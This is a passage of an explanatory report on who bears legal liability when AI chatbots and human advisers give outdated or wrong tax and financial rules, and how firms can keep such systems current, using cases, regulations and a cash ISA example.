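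Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether the chatbot was repeating an earlier policy or inventing one. The distinction didn't affect Air Canada's liability, and it shouldn't for a tax rule either. A company whose assistant contradicts the current rule on its own website would have trouble defending itself by showing that the answer used to be right. But tribunal decisions of this kind don't bind other courts, and the sum was small.

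New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. In March 2024 the news organisation The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling them to break the law. The chatbot said that employers could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Both practices had been illegal for many years, so these answers were simply wrong rather than outdated. The chatbot also said that shops could refuse cash, which was true until late 2020, when a city law began requiring most of them to accept it. That answer may have been outdated, or it may equally have been a general American answer that didn't account for local law.

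Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online as a pilot, with stronger warnings. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced plans to shut it down, calling it unusable.

In the tax case *Harber v. HMRC* (2023), Felicity Harber appealed against a penalty of about £3,265 for not telling HMRC about a capital gain on a property. She gave the tribunal nine decisions in which taxpayers had supposedly won on similar grounds, but an AI system had invented all nine. The tribunal accepted that Harber hadn't known this but dismissed her appeal.

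The closest precedent for outdated advice is *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), which didn't involve AI. Charles Richmond, a retired welder for the US Navy, received a disability pension that would stop if he earned too much. He asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn. Congress had tightened the test in 1982, so that one year of high earnings ended the pension, but the office gave him the old rule, which required two. He worked extra hours and lost six months of pension, nearly $4,000. The Supreme Court held that he couldn't recover it, because wrong advice from an official can't entitle anyone to public money that the statute withholds.

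So a customer may be able to recover losses from an airline that gave the wrong rule, but a citizen misinformed by a government office may not. A business that had followed MyCity's advice on tips would probably have been in the same position as Richmond.

### The taxpayer

A tax office collects what the law requires, whatever the taxpayer's source said. The remaining question is whether it can add a penalty.

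In the United States, the accuracy-related penalty is 20% of the underpayment. It applies to negligence, and also to a "substantial understatement", which for an individual means one that exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax. If the homeowner with the solar panels claims the expired $7,500 credit and the correct tax for the year was $20,000, the understatement passes both tests. The penalty is

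$$0.20 \times \$7{,}500 = \$1{,}500$$

on top of the $7,500 and interest.

The taxpayer can avoid the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith. Under the Treasury's regulations, the most important factor is usually how hard the taxpayer tried to work out the correct tax. An honest misunderstanding of the law can qualify if it was reasonable given the taxpayer's experience and education.

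Reliance on an adviser can also qualify. The Tax Court set out three conditions in *Neonatology Associates v. Commissioner* (2000):

- the adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise,
- the taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information,
- the taxpayer relied on the adviser's judgment in good faith.

A chatbot's answer fits this defence poorly because the chatbot holds no licence and the regulations define advice as the analysis or conclusion of "a person, other than the taxpayer". A court might still treat the answer as evidence that the taxpayer made an effort, particularly if the taxpayer also opened the official page it cited.

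Tax software is the nearest comparison, and the courts have been strict. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court said tax software is only as good as the information the user enters, and upheld the penalty. It was more lenient in *Olsen v. Commissioner* (2011), where a careful taxpayer had made one isolated mistake when copying figures into the program. In both cases the user made the error, whereas an outdated chatbot answer is the program's error, which helps the taxpayer's case. However, a general chatbot isn't built for tax returns and carries a warning to check important information, and both facts weaken that case.

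Another defence is "substantial authority", meaning that statutes, regulations or rulings gave the taxpayer's position strong enough support. An outdated rule normally doesn't qualify, because under the regulations an authority stops counting once a body with the power to do so has overruled or modified it. Retroactive law is a partial exception, because the taxpayer can rely on authority that existed either when filing the return or on the last day of the tax year. If Congress changes a rule in March and applies the change to the previous year, someone who followed the old rule may owe more tax but avoid this penalty.

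The IRS is likely to be more lenient with a taxpayer who relied on its own guidance than with one who relied on a chatbot's answer. Under IRS policy since 2021, a taxpayer who reasonably relies in good faith on one of its published FAQs won't face an accuracy-related penalty if the answer turns out to be wrong, though they still owe the tax. An assistant that links to the official page and shows the date of the copy it read therefore gives its user some legal protection that a figure alone would not.

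### The professional

An accountant who copies an outdated figure from an AI tool into a client's return is still responsible for it. In the United States, a paid preparer whose return understates tax because of an unreasonable position owes a penalty of $1,000 or half the fee for the work, whichever is greater. For wilful or reckless conduct, the penalty rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75% of the fee. A preparer can defend against the penalty by showing reasonable cause and good faith.

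Treasury rules known as Circular 230 require lawyers, accountants and other practitioners who deal with the IRS to exercise due diligence over the accuracy of the documents they prepare. In 2024 the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, added a section to its standards for tax work that allows members to rely on tools, but not in place of their own professional judgment. Checking whether a rule was in force for the client's tax year is a basic part of that judgment.

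The client can also sue for negligence. Courts generally don't award the tax itself, for the same reason as with the £2,000 above. The claim is usually for penalties, extra fees and sometimes interest. A client who bought solar panels on an accountant's advice might recover more by proving that they wouldn't have bought them if the advice had been correct.

The main legal advantage of a human adviser is that a paid professional has duties to the client, and often insurance that covers breaches of them. A human isn't always more accurate, since the IRS office staff in the audits described earlier gave many wrong answers.

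### The firm that deploys the tool

Moffatt's case suggests that a company is responsible for its chatbot's answers much as it is for its web pages. British financial regulation takes a similar approach. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report commissioned by the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, states that firms remain responsible for the services they provide even when they use another company's model.

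A bank whose assistant quotes an expired allowance can't send the customer to the model's developer for compensation. The bank may try to recover its own loss from the developer, but suppliers' contracts commonly limit how much it can claim.

Some firms voluntarily accept part of the risk. Intuit guarantees TurboTax's calculations and will pay IRS penalties and interest caused by a calculation error, but it doesn't promise to pay the underlying tax. The guarantee therefore covers roughly what a court would treat as the customer's real loss.

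Regulators can also act against a firm that oversells its tool. In early 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order requiring DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000. The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. The order concerned advertising, not outdated law, but a company that promises up-to-date tax answers without checking them would run a similar risk.

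### Regulated advice and the Mills Review

British consumers who get bad investment advice from an authorised firm can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay. If the firm has failed, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme may pay instead. The Financial Conduct Authority told The Guardian that neither covers advice from general-purpose AI tools.

Investment advice is also a regulated activity in the EU. Euronews (2025) reported that, according to the EU's markets regulator, no publicly available AI tool was authorised to give it.

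Tax advice is different because it isn't a regulated financial activity in its own right in the UK. Someone who got the old capital gains rate from an independent tax adviser might not be able to complain to the Ombudsman either. They could still sue the adviser or complain to a professional body, but someone who got the rate from a free chatbot has no ready equivalent of either option.

Mills found that about 26% of British consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that few realise the formal routes to redress won't apply.

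The review, published on 6 July 2026, doesn't create a right to compensation. According to Which?, it discussed whether consumers could get compensation from AI firms for inaccurate advice, but they can't yet do so through the financial system. The review's first recommendation is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter", the boundary between activities the FCA regulates and those it doesn't. PwC reports that this recommendation includes a review of general-purpose AI tools and possible new powers for the FCA.

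*Report issued by the Mills Review*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, states that the FCA will review the perimeter within three to six months, which would mean by early January 2027. mallowstreet's *AI used by third of recent pension and investment consumers* says the FCA should consider a review, on the same timescale, of how consumers use AI. mallowstreet's more cautious wording fits the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026), which presents all seven recommendations as matters for the board to consider.

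### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive might make developers liable for outdated answers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software and AI systems as products. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

It also deals with missing updates. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. Under article 11, this defence fails if the defect comes from a lack of software updates that were needed to keep the product safe and were within the manufacturer's control. A developer that leaves a known safety fault in its system therefore can't defend itself by showing that the system was sound when it was released.

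But the directive doesn't cover the money people usually lose by relying on an outdated tax rule. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, state that purely economic loss doesn't trigger liability on its own. The directive would therefore cover neither the shareholder's £600 penalty nor the homeowner's missing $7,500. Its duty to update concerns safety, so it would rarely apply to a missing tax figure.

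An outdated medical answer could come closer to creating liability, because a patient harmed by an old drug dose from an AI system would have suffered a personal injury. Even then, the developer might argue that the fault lay in the information, since the recitals also state that information is not a product. It is uncertain how courts will separate an AI system from the information it produces.

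Whether someone can recover financial losses caused by outdated advice depends on contract terms and each country's negligence law. French law has no general bar on claims for purely financial loss, while German law allows them only in limited circumstances outside a contract. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

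### What a disclaimer does in court

Whether a disclaimer protects a company depends partly on what the user could reasonably have expected. In the English case *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a bank whether one of its customers was creditworthy. The bank said the customer was, but gave the reference "without responsibility". The customer went out of business, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords accepted that a person could be liable for careless statements that cause financial loss, but held that the disclaimer protected the bank.

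In *Smith v. Eric S. Bush* (1989), a surveyor working for a mortgage lender missed a dangerous chimney in a modest house. The surveyor had disclaimed liability to the buyer. By then a statute required such disclaimers to be reasonable, and the Lords held that this one was unreasonable because the surveyor knew that the buyer would probably rely on the report, and could insure against mistakes more easily than the buyer could bear the loss.

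A general chatbot with a warning beside every answer resembles the bank, while a paid tax assistant that advertises reliable answers to ordinary taxpayers is closer to the surveyor.

Disclaimers helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in the US state of Georgia in 2025. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. The court dismissed the claim partly because OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about mistakes, so a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the output as fact. The journalist hadn't believed it, which made the case easier for OpenAI than a claim by someone who had lost money by relying on an answer.

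Developers' terms can also limit how much users recover. OpenAI's terms for American users have capped its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, so the cap for someone using the free version is $100. Consumer law in the UK and the EU can override unfair terms, so such a cap may not hold there.

A warning may have more legal effect than practical effect. General warnings did little to change people's decisions in the experiments described earlier, but they can weaken a user's claim against the company, and perhaps a taxpayer's plea of reasonable cause. To treat warnings fairly, a court would ask whether the warning gave the user a practical way to find the mistake. A label that reads "last checked 30 June 2025" does this at least for someone who asks in August, because it shows that the answer may miss changes made since that date.

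### Whether developers should be liable

Supporters of developer liability point out that users are usually the least able to discover that a rule has changed. The developer can make the model search, show dates or decline to answer, and one such improvement reaches millions of users. A developer that never pays for outdated answers has less reason to spend money preventing them. Liability would also spread losses. A £600 penalty is serious for many households, but a developer could insure against such claims or add the cost to subscriptions.

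Opponents of liability reply that the developer of a general model doesn't know what the user will do with an answer, and often lacks the facts that decide which rule applies. A user who asks for "the capital gains rate" may have sold before or after 30 October 2024, when the UK raised its main rates. American courts have long been wary of holding people liable to anyone who might rely on their words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

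Among AI systems, a general chatbot that explains how capital gains tax works resembles the encyclopedia, while a system that takes a user's transactions and returns the figure for box 12 of a form is much more like a chart.

Broad liability might also harm consumers. According to Mills, only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice. If a developer had to pay for every outdated figure, it might refuse all tax questions, and people who can't afford an adviser would lose explanations that are often correct. But wrong figures don't help those people either, and nobody has measured how many questions developers would refuse.

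The case for liability is strongest where a company sells a system for tax or financial decisions, states that its answers are current, and gives a rule that had already been replaced when the user asked. The company chose the subject and can look up the current law. Liability for penalties, interest and spending proven to be wasted would match the harm, and TurboTax's guarantee shows that a company can afford to cover at least the first two. The case is weakest where a free general chatbot gives an answer that was right when the user asked, and a legislature later changes the rule retroactively. No developer could have prevented that error, and a human adviser who gave the same answer on the same day wouldn't have been negligent.

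## Who must update the system, when and how

People do most of the work of preventing outdated answers, even where software helps. Someone has to notice that a rule has changed, work out which answers the change affects, and check that the system applies the new rule from the right date.

In Britain, adults can put their whole £20,000 yearly allowance for tax-free ISAs (Individual Savings Accounts) in cash. In November 2025 the government announced that savers under 65 could put only £12,000 a year in cash from 6 April 2027. On 28 October 2026 it cancelled the plan. Anyone running a savings assistant therefore had to prepare for the new limit and then make sure the assistant never applied it.

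### Following one change through the system

The first step is to detect the change. HMRC told the firms that manage ISAs about the new limit in *Tax-free savings newsletter 19* (2025). HMRC's factsheet *ISA reform 2027* (2026) added the details in June, including a 22% charge on interest from cash held in other kinds of ISA and a ban on moving money from those ISAs into cash ISAs. The government published draft regulations on 16 July.

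Software can detect such publications quickly. A tracker that compares copies of government web pages recorded the consultation on *The Individual Savings Account (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) about a minute after it went online. But the alert shows only that a page is new or has changed, and this page was for a consultation on a draft that was not yet law.

Someone then has to decide whether the change alters any answer. The draft didn't alter the answer to "How much can I put in a cash ISA this year?", but it did change what a helpful answer about the following year would say. The team therefore needs to record each rule's status, such as announced, draft, law but not yet applicable, in force, or cancelled. HMRC warned readers of its factsheets that the details might change after consultation.

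Next, a named expert reads the official text and approves the new answer, its dates and its exceptions. A model can draft a comparison of the old and new rules, but an expert should check it, because automated searches for current answers were wrong about one time in ten in the study by Jiang and colleagues. The ISA plan had an exception that could easily be left out of a summary. The full £20,000 cash limit would have applied from the start of the tax year in which a saver turned 65. A saver turning 65 on 1 March 2028 would have had the full limit from 6 April 2027.

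The team stores the approved version next to the old one in a versioned corpus, with the dates and status of each. It then looks for everything that depends on the rule. Besides the answer about the limit, this could include advice on transfers, a savings calculator, answers that the system saves for reuse, figures in the model's instructions, and gold answers in the test. If the team has kept a list of the rules behind each answer, it can look up the affected answers. Otherwise it has to search for "£20,000", which also finds mentions of the overall ISA limit, even though that limit is not changing.

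The team tests the update on a copy of the system, using questions dated before and after 6 April 2027. It should also rerun its older questions, because a change to one rule can make answers about other rules wrong.

Both versions of the rule can go live before the change date, as long as the system uses the one that applies on the date in question. Replacing the old text on 6 April would give wrong answers to anyone who asks in May about a payment made in March. The team also deletes saved answers that used the old rule, and keeps the previous release so it can go back if something breaks.

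After the release, the firm asks the system a few fixed questions every day and reads a sample of real conversations and complaints. It keeps a record of the source text, the expert's approval, the test results and the time each version went live. With that record and the conversation logs, the firm can find out which answer a customer received on a given day and whether it was correct at the time.

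### The limit that never took effect

On 27 October 2026, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Backs Cut to Under-65 Cash ISA Limit to £12,000* (2026) said the lower limit would take effect in April, under regulations already before Parliament. The next day the Chancellor, John Healey, cancelled the cut. Thomas's Which? article, *Stocks and shares Isa cash interest tax cancelled in Autumn Budget 2026*, explains that the 22% charge and the transfer ban were also cancelled.

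| Question from a 40-year-old saver | Correct answer on 27 October 2026 | Correct answer on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much can I pay into a cash ISA in the tax year ending 5 April 2027? | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| How much in the tax year starting 6 April 2027? | £12,000 under the planned rules | £20,000 |
| Will I pay tax in May 2027 on interest from cash in my stocks and shares ISA? | Yes, a planned 22% charge | No |
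| Can I move money from that ISA to a cash ISA in May 2027? | No, under the planned rules | Yes |

The test should also include the saver who turns 65 in March 2028. That saver's cash limit is £20,000 in both columns, so a system that answered £12,000 in October missed the exception.

A corpus built only from legislation could still lead to a wrong answer after the cancellation. Financial News' *HMRC drops under-65 cash Isa cut* (2026) reports that the government is to revoke the amending regulations from 6 April 2027, the day the lower limit was due to start. Until the corpus includes that revocation, it holds a £12,000 limit starting on that date, and a date filter would select that limit for a question about May 2027, so someone has to manually mark that version as cancelled.

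Once the revocation is in the corpus, the £12,000 version starts and ends on the same day, so the date filter can never select it. The system can still use the text to explain why an article or adviser mentioned £12,000 in October.

Releasing updates automatically on a set date would be risky here. A team that finished its work in September and scheduled the £12,000 answer for 6 April would publish a wrong limit, even if it had done every earlier step correctly. The team needs to check the official position again shortly before the change date.

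The team also has to go through the whole Budget, not just undo the ISA update. Wilson's *Chancellor announces cash Isa U-turn, but hikes savings tax further* reports that the same Budget raised tax on savings interest by more than the government had previously planned for April 2027. A savings assistant needs that change too.

### When different firms own the parts

Suppose a bank offers the savings assistant. It rents the model from an AI developer, buys a versioned corpus from a legal publisher, and uses a software firm's product to connect the two. The work could be divided like this:

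| Step | Who is responsible | What they need from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a change in the law | Publisher | The bank's list of subjects to cover |
| Decide whether it alters an answer | Bank | The publisher's comparison of old and new text |
| Approve the new answer | Named expert at the bank | The official text |
| Store the version with its dates | Publisher | The expert's corrections |
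| Find dependent answers and tests | Software firm | The bank's own pages and calculators |
| Test before and after the change date | Software firm, with gold answers from the bank | A copy of the system to test on |
| Release | Bank decides, software firm carries it out | Notice of any change to the model |
| Monitor | Bank | Conversation logs from the software firm |
| Keep the record | Bank | Version histories from all three suppliers |

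The bank should decide for itself whether an answer is correct, because it is the one with duties to customers. It can rely on its suppliers only for what their contracts require. The publisher's contract should state how soon after publication a new law will be in the corpus, and the developer's should require notice before the developer changes or withdraws a model. A new model can change answers even when the law is the same, so the bank should rerun its full test whenever the model changes.

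Problems are most likely where each firm thinks another is watching for changes. A publisher that has agreed to supply legislation may have no duty to report a Budget speech. In that case, nobody would have marked the £12,000 limit as cancelled in October unless the bank's own staff had done it.

If the assistant searches the web and has no corpus, the bank has to detect changes itself. When people ask a general chatbot the same question, usually no expert has approved the answer. A developer can't realistically assign an expert to every rule in every country, but it could do so for a short list of figures that many people ask about, such as tax allowances and deposit protection limits.

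### The IRS collection chatbot

Since December 2021 the IRS has run an automated chatbot for people with unpaid balances or missing returns. It gives prewritten responses on set topics and doesn't use generative AI, so its faults can't come from a model making things up. TIGTA's audit *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (June 2026) found that the IRS had never assessed the accuracy of its collection chat services and had no performance measures for them.

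In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 response paths, each running from the opening menu to the closing survey, and judged that 29 (14%) needed improvement. Some responses contained broken links, and one offered a form to download without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors also typed 53 search terms. For 44 of them (83%), the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave a poor response. "Debit Card", for example, returned only the opening menu, and other terms produced computer code.

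Users could report such faults in a short survey at the end, which asks whether the information was helpful. In the last message, the IRS thanks them and says it is collecting their feedback to improve the service. When TIGTA asked for the survey results, officials replied that they neither collect nor review them.

The audit didn't test whether the responses matched current law, so it can't show how many were outdated. But an agency that misses dead links in its own chatbot could easily miss an expired figure too.

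It also shows how upkeep can stall when it involves both an organisation and its supplier. Statistics for the live chat service, which IRS employees staff, showed one employee handling 603 conversations at once, although the system allows only three. The IRS asked the vendor in July 2025 to find the cause, and the two were still looking in December. The vendor had also set the system to provide only 18 months of report data. The IRS normally has three years to assess more tax on a return, so a firm that kept its conversation logs for only 18 months might be unable to show in a later dispute what a customer had read.

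The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations. It said it had fixed the broken links and poor responses and had asked the vendor to let users write comments.

Upkeep also needs staff. A March 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counts 126 active AI projects at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Between January and May 2025, the IRS's research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full or part time, about a tenth of the unit's staff. The team that oversees the use of AI lost more than three quarters of its staff, including contractors. Half of another technology team left, and the IRS paused or suspended that team's support for 10 of its 11 projects.

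The office that handles contracts lost over 40% of its staff, and about 80% of the AI projects involve some contracting. Officials expected delays in changing and renewing contracts, which could hold up repairs that only the vendor can make.

GAO also reports that fewer enforcement staff means fewer audits, and so less data on how audits turn out. Officials warned that when a new tax law changes how people behave, they may not have enough of this data to retrain the models that help select returns for audit. A chatbot needs a different kind of data, but in *2025 Tax Filing* (2026), published eight days earlier, GAO warns that the staff losses threaten the agency's ability to implement tax law changes in general.

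GAO based its account of the effects largely on what IRS officials expected, and didn't measure whether chatbot answers got worse. The IRS agreed with all eight recommendations in the AI report. Its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, said the agency remains dedicated to meeting federal standards for AI (Washington Times, 2026).

### Fixed reviews and reviews triggered by new law

A team can review its answers at fixed intervals or whenever a legislature changes the law. To see what a fixed interval costs, suppose that facts change at a steady rate λ and that the team reviews and corrects all of them every *T* years. The share that is outdated *t* years after a review is 1 − e^(−λt). The average over the whole interval is

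$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt = 1-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

If 10% of the facts change in a year, λ is about 0.105.

| Review | Average share outdated |
|---|---|
| Every year | 5.1% |
| Every quarter | 1.3% |
| Every month | 0.4% |

These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured the rate for a typical tax assistant. They are also based on changes being spread evenly over the year. If all the changes take effect just after the annual review, 10% of the answers are outdated all year. British tax is closer to this case, because many changes start on 6 April. A team that checks its answers every March against only the law in force that day would give last year's figures for eleven months.

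Reviews triggered by new law can do much better than quarterly reviews. If the team corrects every answer within five days of a change, no more than about 0.14% of answers are outdated on average. But when the team misses a change, the affected answers stay outdated. If it misses one change in ten and does no other reviews, about 5% of its answers will be outdated after five years, and the share will keep growing. Adding a full annual review brings the average share of outdated answers down to about 0.65%, half the figure for quarterly reviews alone.

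The IRS requires project teams to check their entries in its inventory of AI projects at least once a year and to update them whenever a change makes them inaccurate. But GAO found that 11 projects had taken a year or more to appear in the inventory, and officials attributed some of the delays to changing definitions of what belonged there.

The team behind a British savings assistant could set alerts for new legislation and official guidance, read every Budget in full, and check all pending changes again in the last days of March. An annual review at a quieter time would catch what the alerts missed.

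### What regulators require

Few AI rules explicitly require a system's information to be current. More often they require accuracy or monitoring in general terms, and an assistant that gives outdated figures would not meet either requirement. These rules also change, so a firm should read the official text in force before relying on a summary.

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such a system to be relevant and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse information on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Organisations that use the system must also monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. An assistant that only explains ISA limits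 or tax rates would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date of these duties for systems of this kind. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027. A provider should confirm the final date in the EU's Official Journal.

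One duty under the Act does help with ordinary assistants. Developers of general-purpose models released since August 2025 must publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template has a field for the latest date on which they collected any. A bank that builds on such a model therefore has an official training cutoff, though the training data may contain little about the months just before it.

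For years, the main model-risk guidance for American banks was SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 2011. It asked banks to keep monitoring their models after release, to check whether changes in products or markets called for adjustments, and to review each model at least once a year. It also covered models bought from vendors. The regulators appear to have replaced it in April 2026 with guidance that excludes generative AI, so a bank should ask its supervisor what applies to a chatbot. Even if no model-risk guidance applies, US law still prohibits banks from deceiving customers, whatever tool they use to answer questions.

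Britain's Financial Conduct Authority applies its existing rules to AI instead of having a separate set. Under its Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, firms must give retail customers information that helps them make timely and properly informed decisions, and must monitor whether customers get good outcomes. A bank whose assistant still presented the £12,000 limit as current in December 2026 would struggle to show it was doing either. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the regulator to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI. In the EU, the markets regulator ESMA reminded investment firms in May 2024 that their duties to clients apply in full when they use AI.

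The White House budget office requires US federal agencies to collect feedback on certain public services and act on it. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration concluded that the IRS was not complying for its chat services. The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 also requires the IRS to develop measures of how well those services perform. Under IRS policy since February 2026, a team of tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers reviews AI projects classed as high-impact.

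None of these rules gives firms a fixed number of days to correct an answer after the law changes. Each firm has to choose its own deadline, and a firm with several suppliers needs to put that deadline in its contracts with them.

### Updating everything or covering less

Strict updating costs money even for rules that no one asks about. Financial News reports that HMRC expects new ISA reporting duties to cost about 500 ISA managers a one-off total of £20 million, or £40,000 each on average. Most of that is for learning the rules and changing systems and procedures. Updating a chatbot would be a small part of that kind of cost, but a firm that covers hundreds of rules has to pay for many such updates.

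A firm can compare the cost of upkeep with the value of the answers. Suppose a topic gets *n* questions a year and each correct answer is worth *v*. Watching for changes costs *w* a year, the rule changes *r* times a year, and each update costs *c*. The topic is worth covering if

$$nv > w + rc$$

Suppose watching the topic costs £500 a year, each update costs £1,500, and the topic needs one update a year. If a correct answer is worth 50p because it saves part of a phone call, the firm needs more than 4,000 questions a year to justify the £2,000. The formula leaves out the harm from mistakes. If a wrong answer could cost a customer thousands of pounds, that harm is a reason either to pay for the updates or to leave the topic out.

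The main argument against covering less is that people still need an answer. If the bank's assistant declines, the customer may ask a general chatbot, where nobody has checked the rule. Deciding what to cover by the number of questions also tends to leave out smaller groups of users. The Spanish version of the IRS chatbot, for example, had no search box, so its users could only choose from menus.

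A firm can avoid much of this loss by leaving out the figures that change and keeping the explanation. How an ISA works changes much less often than the amount people can pay in. An assistant could explain the account and link to the official page for the limit, which needs far less upkeep than a corpus of every allowance and exception. This works less well for someone who needs a calculation, because they are asking for a figure.

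A small firm would do better to start with the few topics its experts can review after every Budget, and to add another only when a named person has time to maintain it. Spending more on the chatbot doesn't replace that person. The IRS spent about $7.2 million from one fund on its chat services over two fiscal years, while nobody measured whether the answers were right.
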